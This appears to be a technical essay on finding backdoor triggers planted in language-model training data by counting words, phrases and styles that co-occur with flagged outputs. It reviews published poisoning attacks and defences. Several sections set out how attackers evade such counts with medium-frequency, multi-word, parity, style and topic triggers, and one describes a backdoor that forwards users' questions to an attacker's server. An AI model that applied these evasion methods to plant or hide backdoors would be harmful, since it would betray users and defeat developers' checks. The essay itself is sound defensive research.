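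The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues does need a trigger that recurs word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to this trigger. That test used one sampling setting where Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510, so the result probably understates what the scanner can find, but a trigger defined by topic leaves few repeated fragments to detect. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a similar limit for methods that search a model's internals for triggers based on meaning. They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

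### Shortlist, then test

Counting words and phrases in the corpus can supply candidate triggers that ToxScreen's token ranking lacks, and testing them on the trained model can rule out those it never learned to react to. A defender with both the corpus and the model could rank words and phrases by G², keep the top 500, and insert each one into 150 held-out prompts. The model should then respond with gibberish to most of the prompts containing "florbix" and almost none of those containing "please".

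The test prompts have to suit the attack. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish can show up on any question, but one that switches off refusals shows up only on requests the model would otherwise refuse. The defender also needs a baseline, because in some models almost any insertion changes the answer. Random words about as common as the candidates can serve as that baseline. A candidate stands out if its ASR is far above theirs, whatever its absolute value.

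The table compares the running time with that of larger searches. The times are based on the vocabulary sizes given by Shen and colleagues and an assumed rate of 20 responses generated and judged per second.

| Candidates | Number | Responses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 500 | 75,000 | 1 hour |
| ToxScreen's pool | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 50 hours |
| Llama 3 vocabulary | 128,257 | 19.2 million | 11 days |
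| Gemma vocabulary | 256,000 | 38.4 million | 22 days |
| All pairs of Llama 3 tokens | 16.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 3,900 years |

Before the defender can make the shortlist, a judge must also flag the outputs in the corpus. For the florbix corpus that means 100,000 judgements, but no new responses. A full search of a single-token vocabulary is slow but possible for a well-funded laboratory. The shortlist helps most with phrases, because the corpus contains only a tiny fraction of all possible phrases, and testing "the year is 2027" takes no more work than testing "pls".

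A shorter list also makes weak backdoors easier to see. The trigger that ranked 345th in Qwen3 4B was ranked against about 24,000 random candidates. If the words on a shortlist of 500 behaved like random tokens, about seven would rank above the trigger, and a person could check them all in an afternoon. The actual number might be higher, because words that occur with harmful answers may be more likely than random ones to provoke them.

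ToxScreen's trigger would probably be on such a list. In the harmful-compliance attacks with 10 percent poison, only the planted examples have harmful answers. If "pls" rarely occurs elsewhere in the data, its PMI is close to 3.3 bits, the maximum for that base rate. Counting would find the token even if the model had barely learned the backdoor, and the insertion test would then show how much of a threat the backdoor was.

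The test cannot recover a trigger that the count missed, such as the synonym substitutions that defeated He and colleagues' filter. It can also reject a real trigger, because some of the attacks in BAIT require two phrases at once, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message, and inserting either alone would do nothing. Testing every pair from a list of 500 would take 18.7 million responses, almost as many as searching Llama 3's whole vocabulary. The test also cannot distinguish planted triggers from natural shortcuts, such as the slurs that Wang and colleagues' test flagged.

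Several studies have tested parts of this combination. The closest is Wang and colleagues' defence, which also inserts candidates from the corpus but chooses them by frequency alone, so it would leave out florbix. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their candidates from the model's own outputs, and Hughes and colleagues put the trigger into the pool by hand. None of these studies measures how often a list ranked by PMI or G² contains a large language model's trigger, or how often an insertion test then picks it out. ToxScreen would be a convenient place to measure both, because Hughes and colleagues have released the models and evaluation code, and most of the poisoned training sets come from public data.

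## Rare triggers and small numbers of poisoned examples

Planting fewer poisoned examples makes a trigger harder to find, but choosing a trigger that is rare in clean text makes it easier to find, because few or no ordinary uses dilute its association with the bad output. A common objection to counting is that an attacker can keep the trigger off the shortlist of suspicious words by keeping everything rare, since a handful of examples in a huge corpus should be too few to detect. This confuses the trigger's frequency in clean text with the number of examples the attacker plants.

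### How few examples are enough

Suppose a word occurs *n* times in a corpus, always with a flagged output. If the word were unrelated to the flag, the probability of this would be about *p₀ⁿ*, where *p₀* is the base rate. With *m* candidate features and an overall significance level *α*, the Bonferroni correction requires this probability to be at most *α/m*, so the word needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(m/\alpha)}{\ln(1/p_0)}$$

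occurrences. With *α* at 0.01, that gives:

| Base rate | Candidate features | All-flagged occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 billion | 6 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 23 |

The defender needs only two more examples to search a billion candidates than to search 50,000. The label's base rate matters more. With two equally common labels, the defender needs 23 occurrences instead of 4.

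The attacker has more room if the trigger is also an ordinary word. Take the florbix corpus again, with 100,000 pairs, a base rate of 1 percent and 50,000 candidates, and suppose 1 percent of the word's ordinary uses carry the flag, like everything else. The word then passes the corrected exact test at roughly these poison counts:

| Ordinary uses of the word | Planted examples needed to pass | PMI at that point (bits) |
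|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 0.6 |

These numbers overstate how well the method works, partly because examples from the same source, as with near-duplicates, are not independent evidence. If flagged examples typically come in groups of ten from one source, four independent pieces of evidence require about 40 examples. A defender can count sources instead of examples, but then an attacker who plants every poisoned example through one source adds only one to the count.

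Even if the trigger passes a significance test, it still ties with one-off words such as marzipan at the top of a PMI ranking, and more phrases tie with it as the corpus grows. If a billion phrases occur once each and the base rate is 1 percent, about 10 million of them will get the maximum score by chance. Requiring a small minimum count removes most of these ties. Among 100 million phrases that occur four times each, only about one should have all four occurrences flagged by chance.

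### How many examples an attacker needs

The defender's thresholds above don't show how many examples an attacker must plant to make the backdoor work. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) measured this in *BFClass*, using BERT and 42,500 full-length film reviews, half of them positive. They inserted words of different frequencies into some reviews, labelled those reviews positive, and looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR above 90 percent.

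The trigger's placement greatly affected the ASR. With 0.5 percent of the reviews poisoned, the word "director" had an ASR of 99.6 percent when it always appeared in the same position, but only 22.9 percent when it appeared at random positions. Random placement required about twice as many planted examples. However, a defender can detect fixed placement by also counting how often each word appears in each position, because "director" appeared in its fixed position about 20 times as often as in other positions.

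Rare words needed the fewest planted examples, but they were also the easiest to find. Li and colleagues plotted each word's document frequency (the share of reviews that contain it) against its purity, here the share of those reviews that carry the word's more common label. Rare triggers were obvious outliers on this plot. More common words needed more planted examples, roughly in proportion to their frequency. The researchers summarised this with a line that serves as a lower bound on the poisoning rate *E* for an ASR above 90 percent:

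$$E\ge 0.092\,\rho+0.15$$

Both *E* and the document frequency *ρ* are percentages. An attacker must poison at least 0.15 percent of the reviews, or 64, if the trigger word almost never occurs in clean reviews, and at least 1.07 percent, or 455, if it occurs in 10 percent of reviews. The slope was lower for classifiers with more parameters, so larger models needed fewer poisoned reviews.

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem et al., 2020) had already described this trade-off. Frequent trigger words are harder to detect but work less well, because they also appear in clean examples and the model confuses those with poisoned ones. Verb tenses showed a similar pattern. A rare tense worked almost perfectly as a trigger, but the attack success rate was about 10 percent lower with a tense that already appeared in 44 percent of the reviews.

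### Words of medium frequency are the hardest to find

The fitted line can be used to calculate the z-score of a trigger that barely works, assuming that the word's ordinary uses split evenly between the two labels and that the labels stay equally common after poisoning. Li and colleagues did not do this calculation.

| Ordinary document frequency | Planted reviews | All reviews with the word | Share labelled positive | z |
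|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 64 | 64 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 103 | 528 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 259 | 2,384 | 55% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 455 | 4,705 | 55% | 6.6 |

With 50,000 candidates, the corrected threshold is a *z* of about 5.1. A trigger with just enough poisoned examples to work falls below this threshold if its ordinary frequency is between about 0.4 and 4 percent, and its *z* is lowest, at 4.4, when that frequency is around 1.4 percent. Rarer triggers exceed the threshold because a larger share of the examples containing them have the target label, and more common ones exceed it because they need so many planted examples. Li and colleagues also conclude that words of medium frequency make the best triggers.

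This gap in the defence is narrow. The line is a rough lower bound from one dataset, and an attacker who can't measure the ASR in advance would want to exceed it by some margin. In their main tests, Li and colleagues used trigger words that already occurred in about 5 percent of reviews and planted 425 copies of each, which gives a *z* of about 8.4. The gap also depends on the high base rate of flagged outputs. If only 1 percent of outputs carried the flag, 103 planted examples among 528 would give a *z* of about 45. Medium-frequency triggers are therefore mainly a problem when labels are balanced, and less of one in fine-tuning data where bad outputs are rare.

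The table also shows a problem with the argument that a working trigger must be nearly pure. In the main tests, each trigger word appeared in about 2,100 ordinary reviews, of which about half should have been negative. Even if all 425 planted reviews also read as negative, only 29 percent of the negative-sounding reviews with the word carried the label "positive". A classifier that relied only on the word should have given the attacker's label about 29 percent of the time, but the ASR was 95 percent. BERT must have learned something more specific, most likely that the inserted word did not fit the text around it. The association between that feature and the attacker's label was probably close to pure, but word counts don't measure it.

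Li and colleagues count something much closer to it. Their detector is ELECTRA, a network trained to recognise which words in a text another model has replaced. They take the single most suspicious word from each review, and for each word *w* they count how often it is the most suspicious one in reviews with each label *l*. The highest of these counts is the word's association score:

$$LA(w)=\max_{l}N_{l,w}$$

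A word counts as a trigger if its score is higher than the minimum poison count that the fitted line predicts for its frequency. "Director" scored 393 against a threshold of 282. "The" scored 713, but its threshold was 3,679 because it occurs in nearly every review. The best-scoring innocent word, "beginnings", scored 4 against a threshold of 65.

The method found every trigger and flagged no other words in the IMDb reviews and in two smaller datasets of about 8,000 examples, each tested with three sets of five trigger words. To remove the poisoned examples, Li and colleagues first discard every example in which a trigger was the most suspicious word. In the other examples that contain a trigger, they delete the trigger and discard the example if this changes the poisoned classifier's prediction. This removed 95 to 97 percent of the poisoned examples. The ASR fell from 91–95 percent to 11–16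 percent, about the same as for a classifier trained only on the clean examples.

When Li and colleagues left out the detector and scored every word in the vocabulary, they still found all the triggers, but fewer than 2 percent of the words they flagged were triggers. Without the detector, the score is just a word's count with its more common label, so it flags many common words. An ordinary word in 5 percent of reviews has to appear with one label in at least 2.5 percent of all reviews, well above the score's threshold of 0.61 percent. A z-score, which compares the count with what chance would produce, would have removed most of these words, though the paper did not test one.

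The detector also has limits. The researchers derived the thresholds by attacking the same kind of classifier they then defended, and ELECTRA would not detect a trigger that fits naturally into its sentence.

### Fewer planted examples in labelled data

He et al. tested their word filter at poisoning rates from 1 to 20 percent, but only with the sentence-structure trigger. The table gives the approximate number of planted examples that survived the filter, calculated from the false acceptance rates, and the ASR (%) before and after filtering.

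| Poisoning rate | Film reviews: survivors | Film reviews: ASR | QNLI: survivors | QNLI: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 | 75.6 → 38.2 | 4 | 87.1 → 4.4 |
| 5% | 24 | 91.1 → 20.8 | 35 | 96.2 → 5.3 |
| 10% | 34 | 93.4 → 23.9 | 50 | 98.0 → 7.2 |
| 20% | 162 | 95.9 → 37.3 | 100 | 99.1 → 19.6 |

A classifier trained without poison had an ASR of 16.9 percent on the film reviews and 3.9 percent on QNLI. Again, the number of surviving examples mattered more than the original poisoning rate. On QNLI, the attack with the least poison left the weakest backdoor. The filter usually did well, but it missed 17 percent of the planted examples in the film reviews at 1 percent poisoning. There were only 673 planted examples in that case, so words such as "when" and "if" probably stood out less from their ordinary uses.

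Counting words worked better at low poisoning rates than filters that use a classifier's internal representations. At 1 percent poison on QNLI, the clustering filter left 99 percent of the poisoned examples in the training data and DAN left 72 percent, and the attack success rate stayed above 80 percent with both. Those filters need enough poisoned examples to form a recognisable group, whereas a word count needs only a few dozen.

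He and colleagues also tested inserted trigger words of low, medium and high frequency, in response to the finding about medium-frequency words. After filtering, the ASR was between 5 and 9 percent in every case, close to that of a clean classifier. They give no separate poisoning rate for this test, so it presumably used 20 percent, as elsewhere. With about 6,000 planted copies of each word, even a word found in 10 percent of the film reviews would have a *z* of about 53, so the experiment is far from the range where medium-frequency triggers are hard to find. Even the tests at a 1 percent poisoning rate used 673 and 1,000 planted examples, and attacks on language models can work with fewer.

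### What 250 documents imply for the count

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed to backdoor a large language model with a rare trigger does not grow in proportion to the corpus. The figure from *BFClass* is a percentage, which implies that a corpus ten times larger needs ten times as much poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens of text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

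Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. When they varied the harmless data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Extra clean data makes poisoned examples harder to find by random sampling, but it can make them easier to find by counting how often a trigger appears with harmful answers. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 250 poisoned examples, 250 refused harmful requests and 1,000 harmless examples. The base rate of harmful answers is 16.7 percent, so a trigger that appears only in the poisoned examples has a PMI of 2.6 bits. With 100,000 harmless examples, the base rate falls to 0.25 percent and the trigger's PMI rises to 8.7 bits. Both the 250 poisoned examples and the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor are far more than the four to six that a significance test needs.

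Extra clean data hurts the defender if the trigger is an ordinary word, because the word's innocent uses grow with the corpus. If a word occurs in 1 percent of pairs, the base rate is 1 percent, and 250 examples are planted, the word's *z* is about 70 in a corpus of 100,000 pairs, 8 in one of 10 million, and 2.5 in one of 100 million. But it is doubtful that 250 examples could turn such a word into a trigger in the largest corpus. Souly and colleagues used a made-up marker and a string of three Latin-looking words as triggers. Neither has ordinary uses that would compete with the poisoned examples, so their result doesn't establish that the number of examples needed stays constant for common words.

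### Backdoors that have to survive post-training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, before they release it, and Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, and the other was any file path that contained a certain company's name.

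With 250 planted documents, the attack success rate after post-training was zero in all five combinations of model and trigger tested, even though an attack counted as a success if just one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model. With 0.1 percent of the corpus poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the file-path trigger worked on 92.7 percent of prompts in that model and the punctuation trigger on 10.5 percent.

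These numbers suggest that an attacker who can poison only the pretraining data needs many more than 250 documents to affect the finished model. That would make the defender's job easier, but I would not set a detection threshold in the thousands on this evidence.

Each experiment with few poisoned documents was run only once, and results varied a lot when other experiments were repeated. The attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply with model size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the file-path trigger worked on 13 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest, so it may take much less poison to backdoor a model of commercial size.

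Hu and colleagues argue that their planted documents are hard to filter out because the most effective ones state the rule in ordinary prose, such as text that looks like a software changelog. They did not test a filter based on counts. Every planted document paired the trigger with a command that fetched the same web address, and an address that recurs in 500,000 documents should be easy to find by counting. But installation instructions for popular software also repeat the same addresses, so a defender would have to check where each common address leads.

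### Ordinary phrases in fine-tuning data

The attacks that need the fewest poisoned examples occur in fine-tuning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to forward a user's question to an attacker-controlled server, which returned correct answers. Later reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so forwarding the question earned more reward than working it out, and the models did it more often. With a trigger, the attack required 9 planted examples on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 on Qwen3-8B, although another experiment in the paper found a threshold of 40 to 45 for Qwen3-8B. Without a trigger, it required about 3,000.

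Lai and colleagues looked for ordinary phrases that are common in public post-training datasets but rare in web text, and compared nine of them as triggers on Qwen3-8B. Long, formulaic instructions worked best. The model forwarded 94 to 95 percent of questions with such a phrase, and between 0 and 18 percent of questions without it. Short medical phrases were much less selective, with the model forwarding 28 to 29 percent of questions without them.

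Such phrases are harder to find than florbix because they also appear in harmless fine-tuning examples. The paper does not say how many. Whether 9 planted examples would be detectable depends on that number and on how rare the bad output is. Suppose only the *k* planted outputs are flagged, which is plausible if normal answers never contact an outside server. If a share *ρ* of all examples contain the phrase, the probability that all *k* flagged examples contain it by chance is about *ρᵏ*. With 50,000 candidates, 9 planted examples pass the corrected test as long as the phrase occurs in less than about 18 percent of the data. With 30 planted examples, the limit is about 60 percent. A precise flag can therefore reveal a common trigger, although other phrases from the same question template would score equally well.

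Such a precise flag is hard to get. Lai and colleagues used a judge model to look for unauthorised actions in a sample of training transcripts, and only 1 of the 22 responses it flagged was a real case. A rule that flags every call to an unfamiliar server would probably have done better, but the defender would have to think of that rule in advance.

This attack is also a reason to count words before testing the model. Before reinforcement learning, the models in the main trigger experiments forwarded at most about 1 percent of questions with the trigger. After it, Qwen3-8B forwarded about 30 percent of them on new questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 73 percent. A defender who inserted the phrase into prompts after fine-tuning would have seen almost no forwarding and might have ruled the phrase out, even though the planted examples were already in the data. Candidates from the count therefore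 need another test after the last stage of training.

### Counting phrases in a trillion tokens

Lai and colleagues chose their triggers by checking how often phrases occur in several large collections of web text, so it is practical for a research team to look up phrases at this scale. A defender has a harder task because they don't know which phrase to look up.

A trillion tokens contain about 5 trillion phrase occurrences of one to five tokens. Correcting for that many candidates is no obstacle. At a base rate of 1 percent, a phrase needs only 8 occurrences, all flagged, to pass. Storage is more of a problem, since a table with 5 trillion entries of 16 bytes each takes up 80 terabytes. The defender can avoid building it by starting from the flagged documents:

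1. Remove near-duplicates and flag the suspicious documents. With 1,000 tokens per document, a trillion tokens make a billion documents. If 0.01 percent of them get a flag, that leaves 100,000.
2. Count the phrases in those 100,000 documents only. They contain about 500 million phrase occurrences, which fit in 8 gigabytes.
3. Keep the phrases that occur in at least 20 flagged documents. There can be at most 25 million of these, and a trigger planted in 250 documents will be among them even if the flag misses most of the poison.
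4. Go through the whole corpus once more and count only the phrases that remain. This supplies the other numbers needed for PMI, G² and the exact test.

The first step, flagging suspicious documents, takes most of the compute. A judge model that handles 20 documents per second would take about 19 months to read a billion documents, or about six days with 100 copies running in parallel. A small language model can flag gibberish with much less compute, because it only has to measure how predictable the text is. That method doesn't work for harmful or subtly wrong text. If flagging misses nearly all of the planted documents, the trigger never reaches the second step.

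## Triggers spread over several words, a style or a meaning

A working backdoor usually leaves a strong association in the training data, but it may involve a combination of features instead of a single word. A distributed trigger is made of several features, none of which identifies it alone. Single-word scores are less effective against such triggers because the defender counts the features separately instead of counting the combination the model responds to.

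### Two common words

The example corpus again has 100,000 questions, 1 percent of them with gibberish answers. Suppose the attacker replaces florbix with two ordinary words, "often" and "between", and plants 250 questions that contain both. Each word also occurs in 10,000 clean questions, about 75 of which have gibberish answers by accident. About 1,000 clean questions contain both words by chance.

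| Feature | Questions | Flagged | Flagged share | PMI (bits) | z | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "often" | 10,250 | 325 | 3.2% | 1.7 | 22 | 371 |
| "often" and "between" | 1,252 | 257 | 20.6% | 4.4 | 70 | 1,190 |

The 3-bit rule would miss both words, though a *z* of 22 is well above the threshold for 50,000 candidates. In a large corpus, many harmless words also score that high. If the defender picks out "often", deleting the 325 flagged examples that contain it removes all of the poison. The defender can therefore remove the poison after finding only one of the two words, though identifying the trigger requires finding the pair.

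This would be a weak backdoor, however. Only about a fifth of the questions with both words have gibberish answers, so a well-trained model should respond to the pair with gibberish about as often. For an ASR of 90 percent, the two words could appear together in no more than about 28 clean questions. The attacker could choose common words that rarely appear together, or add more words. Four words that each occur in a tenth of the questions would all appear together by chance in only about 10 questions out of 100,000. Either way, almost all questions with the full combination would have gibberish answers, and its PMI would rise to about 6.5 bits, while each word alone would stay at 1.7. Any two of the four words would still score 4.4 bits, so a defender who counts pairs would find pieces of the longer trigger.

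Models do not learn to require both words unless the training data force them to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, trained models on poisoned sentences that contained two trigger words and found that either word alone often set off the behaviour. They fixed this by adding two clean sentences for every poisoned one, each with just one of the words. Their attacker distributes a trained model, but the arithmetic is the same for a poisoned corpus. If neither word occurs elsewhere, half of each word's sentences are now clean, which lowers its PMI by only one bit. The thousands of ordinary uses that common words already have are what hide the trigger.

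### The price of counting combinations

A vocabulary of 50,000 words makes 1.25 billion possible pairs. The Bonferroni correction copes with that easily:

| Feature | Possible candidates | z needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 50,000 | 5.1 |
| Word pairs | 1.25 billion | 6.7 |
| Word triples | 21 trillion | 8.0 |

The correction fails only when the defender allows combinations of any size. *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* (2017) points out that *d* features have 2ᵈ combinations, and that correcting for all of them makes it almost impossible to find anything. With 50,000 words and a base rate of 1 percent, a combination would have to occur about 7,500 times, always with a flag, to pass the correction, but the corpus has only 1,000 flagged answers.

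Statisticians avoid this with an observation Tarone made in 1990. A combination that occurs only once can never have a p-value below the base rate, so it cannot pass a strict test whatever its output is. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) explains that such combinations can therefore be left out of the correction. The LAMP algorithm, described in *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014), finds the remaining combinations with the methods shops use to find products that customers often buy together. These methods are fast because a combination is never more frequent than its parts, so if a pair is too rare, they can skip every triple that contains it.

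In the florbix corpus, if each question has 20 different words, the 1,000 questions with flagged answers contain about 6.2 million combinations of up to four words, counting repeats. A laptop can store these and look up how often each occurs in the rest of the corpus.

False alarms are a larger problem. Every pair that joins "florbix" to a common word is as pure as "florbix" itself, so one word strongly associated with the flag produces dozens of significant pairs, and innocent words with a strong association do the same. A defender can remove most of these by keeping only pairs that score higher than the sum of their two words' scores. "Florbix" with "the" gains nothing over "florbix" alone. "Often" with "between" scores 4.4 bits, while the words' own scores add up to 3.3. If the two never appeared together in clean text, the gain would be 3.3 bits instead of about 1. But ordinary language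 also has combinations like this. If the flag marks harmful answers, "make" and "bomb" together will score far above either word, even without an attacker.

### When every single-word score is zero

The worst case for counting is parity, in which the attacker's output appears when exactly one of two words is present. Suppose 100,000 labelled texts divide evenly into four groups:

| | "between" absent | "between" present |
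|---|---|---|
| "often" absent | 25,000 normal | 25,000 flagged |
| "often" present | 25,000 flagged | 25,000 normal |

"Often" occurs in 50,000 texts, and half of them carry the flag, which is also the base rate. PMI, *z* and G² are therefore exactly zero for "often", and the same is true for "between". More data would not change this. A defender who discards features with a low flagged share also misses the pair, because texts with both words never carry the flag. The defender has to count texts that contain "often" *without* "between". If the rule involves three words and depends on whether an odd number of them are present, each individual word and each pair scores zero.

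This trick requires many extra examples when bad outputs are rare. Suppose neither word occurs elsewhere, the base rate is 1 percent, and the attacker plants 125 poisoned questions with each word alone. To keep each word's PMI below 1 bit, the attacker must also plant more than 6,000 harmless questions that contain both. The attacker needs far fewer when labels are balanced, since as many harmless examples as poisoned ones for each word bring its PMI close to zero. Networks are also known to struggle to learn parity over many inputs, so long versions of the trick may not work at all. But Zhang and colleagues allow for "exactly one of these words" as a trigger, so a defender should take the two-word case seriously.

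### Common tokens and borrowed models

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, built triggers from several tokens that are individually common but rarely occur together. They were studying distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model to copy a larger teacher. When they distilled six existing backdoored models on a public instruction dataset, the students' ASR stayed below 6 percent. The dataset hardly contained the old triggers because they were so rare, so the students had no backdoor behavior to copy. With the new triggers made of common tokens, the students' ASR reached about 60 percent, while students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time (20 percent after training on mathematics).

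The teacher's own training data would be easy to check. To sharpen the contrast, De Muri and colleagues removed every clean instruction that contained a possible trigger word. Each trigger word therefore appeared only in poisoned examples and had the highest possible PMI, even if it was a common English word.

The student's data are the hard case because they contain the trigger words one at a time, in harmless instructions with almost entirely harmless answers, which leaves almost no flagged outputs to count. The student still learns the backdoor because it copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a single trigger word already makes a harmful answer slightly more probable. One option would be to replace the yes-or-no flag with the teacher's probability of starting a harmful answer, averaged for each word. The student's developer already has the probabilities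 this requires. Nobody seems to have tried this, and words from harmful requests would also score highly.

Other attacks divide the trigger between different parts of the input. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that works only when one key phrase appears in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the pieces are spread over a whole conversation. A defender who counts word pairs within single messages would never see those pieces together. Counting within whole conversations would capture them, but a conversation of 500 different words contains about 125,000 pairs, compared with 190 for a question of 20 different words.

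### Many words with a slight tilt

An attacker also doesn't need a fixed combination of words. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) worked common words such as "just", "really" and "film" into reviews that were already positive and labelled positive, which made each word slightly more typical of positive reviews. At test time, the model classified a negative review as positive when it had been rewritten to include several of these words.

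Each word has to contribute only a little, as a rough calculation shows. A film review in their data has about 19 words, and the attack may alter about seven. Suppose the words act independently and must together move the odds of "positive" from even to ten to one. Then each word needs odds of only 1.39 to 1, so 58 percent of the reviews containing it are positive. Its PMI with the positive label is 0.22 bits, and it must occur about 340 times for its *z* to reach 3.

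Gupta and colleagues altered 1 percent of a set of 6,920 film reviews, or about 69 reviews. Their attack had an ASR of 62.8 percent with BERT, compared with 30.9 percent for a sentence-structure trigger and 17.0 percent for a trigger based on the style of the Bible. It needed so few examples partly because it builds on correlations between words and labels already in the clean data, like those Gardner and colleagues found for "for" and "to". To exploit these correlations well, the attacker needs the word counts of the whole corpus. When Gupta and colleagues let the attack use only the examples it contributed, the ASR fell to 32.3 percent. This limit protects private data better than public datasets, which an attacker can download.

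Their own defence, DeBITE, computes every word's z-score with every label and deletes all words that score above 3, keeping the rest of each text. They compared it with five other defences on the film reviews, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The table gives the ASR in percent:

| Defence | BITE | Sentence structure | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 49.9 | 31.5 |
| DeBITE | 56.7 | 33.9 | 27.9 |
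| Best of the other five | 60.3 | 47.8 | 26.7 |

DeBITE did best against two of the three attacks, including the one that uses a sentence structure as its trigger, which DeBITE was not designed for. But against BITE itself, the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Chen and Dai's keyword method, which looks for words with a large effect on the trained network, did worse, lowering the ASR by less than a percentage point.

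Lowering the threshold would catch more of the tilted words but also delete more words that express a genuine opinion. Gupta and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 based on how much accuracy they were willing to lose, and it already lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about a point. The cut-off that He and colleagues used, 18 standard deviations from the mean, was set for triggers that stand out and would probably have caught nothing here.

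A better feature might be the combined tilt of the words in a single text. A planted review contains several tilted words, most with no obvious connection to praise. A defender could add up the tilts of words like "just" and "and", leave out words like "wonderful", and look at the reviews with the highest totals. This is one feature instead of 50,000, so it needs hardly any correction for multiple tests. However, it would also flag honest reviewers with a chatty style. None of the defences in the comparison uses this feature.

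In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), four older triggers (inserted words, a sentence, a structure and a style) generally achieved a higher ASR than BITE in clean-label attacks once the examples to poison were chosen more carefully. Inserted words and sentences leave a far more concentrated trace than BITE does, so an attacker who cares most about success has some reason to use a trigger that counting can find.

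### Sentence structure and style

Changing the structure of a sentence also changes its words, which is probably why He and colleagues' word filter caught most of the restructured examples. Their experiments may overstate how well both the filter and the attack work, because the paraphrasing program often garbled the text. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) gives an example in which "routine, harmless diversion and little else" became "If it's routine, it's not there." Seven students who read such reviews agreed with the intended sentiment for only 17.7 percent of them. Part of the ASR could therefore come from examples with the wrong label, which He and colleagues also suspected because even a clean classifier made so many mistakes on the restructured texts. A cleaner rewrite might also leave different word patterns for the filter to detect.

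*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual style attack, in which a program rewrites texts to sound like the Bible or like poetry. This adds characteristic words, such as "behold" in Biblical English, which a word count should detect. You and Lowd therefore reduced the style to a single attribute, such as old-fashioned diction or informal slang, and had a modern language model do the rewriting. For example, "Routine, harmless diversion" became "just a chill, low-key distraction". With 5 percent of the film reviews poisoned, the slang attribute had an ASR of 97.3 percent against RoBERTa, slightly above the 95.9 percent for a full imitation of tweets. The students missed 64 percent of the planted reviews that used the single attribute and 54 percent of those that imitated tweets.

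A word count is more likely to detect the attribute when fewer different words carry it. With 346 planted reviews among 6,920 others, suppose a slang word appears in 2 percent of the ordinary reviews, evenly split between the labels. If it also appears in 30 percent of the planted ones, its *z* is about 6, enough to stand out. If it appears in only 10 percent of them because the rewriter varies its slang, its *z* is about 2. You and Lowd did not test a filter that counts words with labels, and the defences they did test were unreliable. One that groups examples by their internal representations reduced the ASR of the full tweet style to zero but left that of the slang attribute at 38.9 percent. Four others, including Chen and Dai's, had no useful effect.

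A defender can respond by counting styles directly. One of You and Lowd's methods for choosing an attribute uses LISA, a tool that scores a text on 768 readable properties, such as whether the author avoids numbers. Their attacker picks a property that is rare in the clean data. A defender can run the same tool and compute a z-score for each property, and with only 768 candidates the threshold is about 4.2. Wang and colleagues similarly found the Bible trigger with a style classifier. But a fixed list covers only the styles its makers thought of, while a language model can rewrite text in any style that someone can describe. Some styles also correlate with a label without any poisoning. For example, angry reviewers use more capital letters.

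Searching the trained model is not an easy alternative. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) tested ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, and found that it flagged several style triggers barely more often than it flagged clean text. The paper also added decoy examples to mislead BAIT, the scanner that tries to recover the attacker's output. BAIT's success rate fell from 91 to 32 percent, while the attack's ASR fell by at most 3.4 points.

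### Topics and people

A semantic trigger is a meaning that activates the backdoor however it is worded. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* examines an attack in which poisoned data train a model to slant its answers whenever a question touches on the attacker's chosen topic.

If the trigger is a person, the poisoned examples are spread over several names. Suppose 250 planted questions use 20 different names and descriptions for one politician, so each appears about 12 times. That is enough to make an odd nickname stand out, but not "the president", which has thousands of ordinary uses. A program that links names to people can merge all 20 into one feature with 250 flagged examples. This adds few candidates, since a corpus mentions fewer people than phrases. The program will miss some indirect references, such as a question about a company's factories that is really about its owner.

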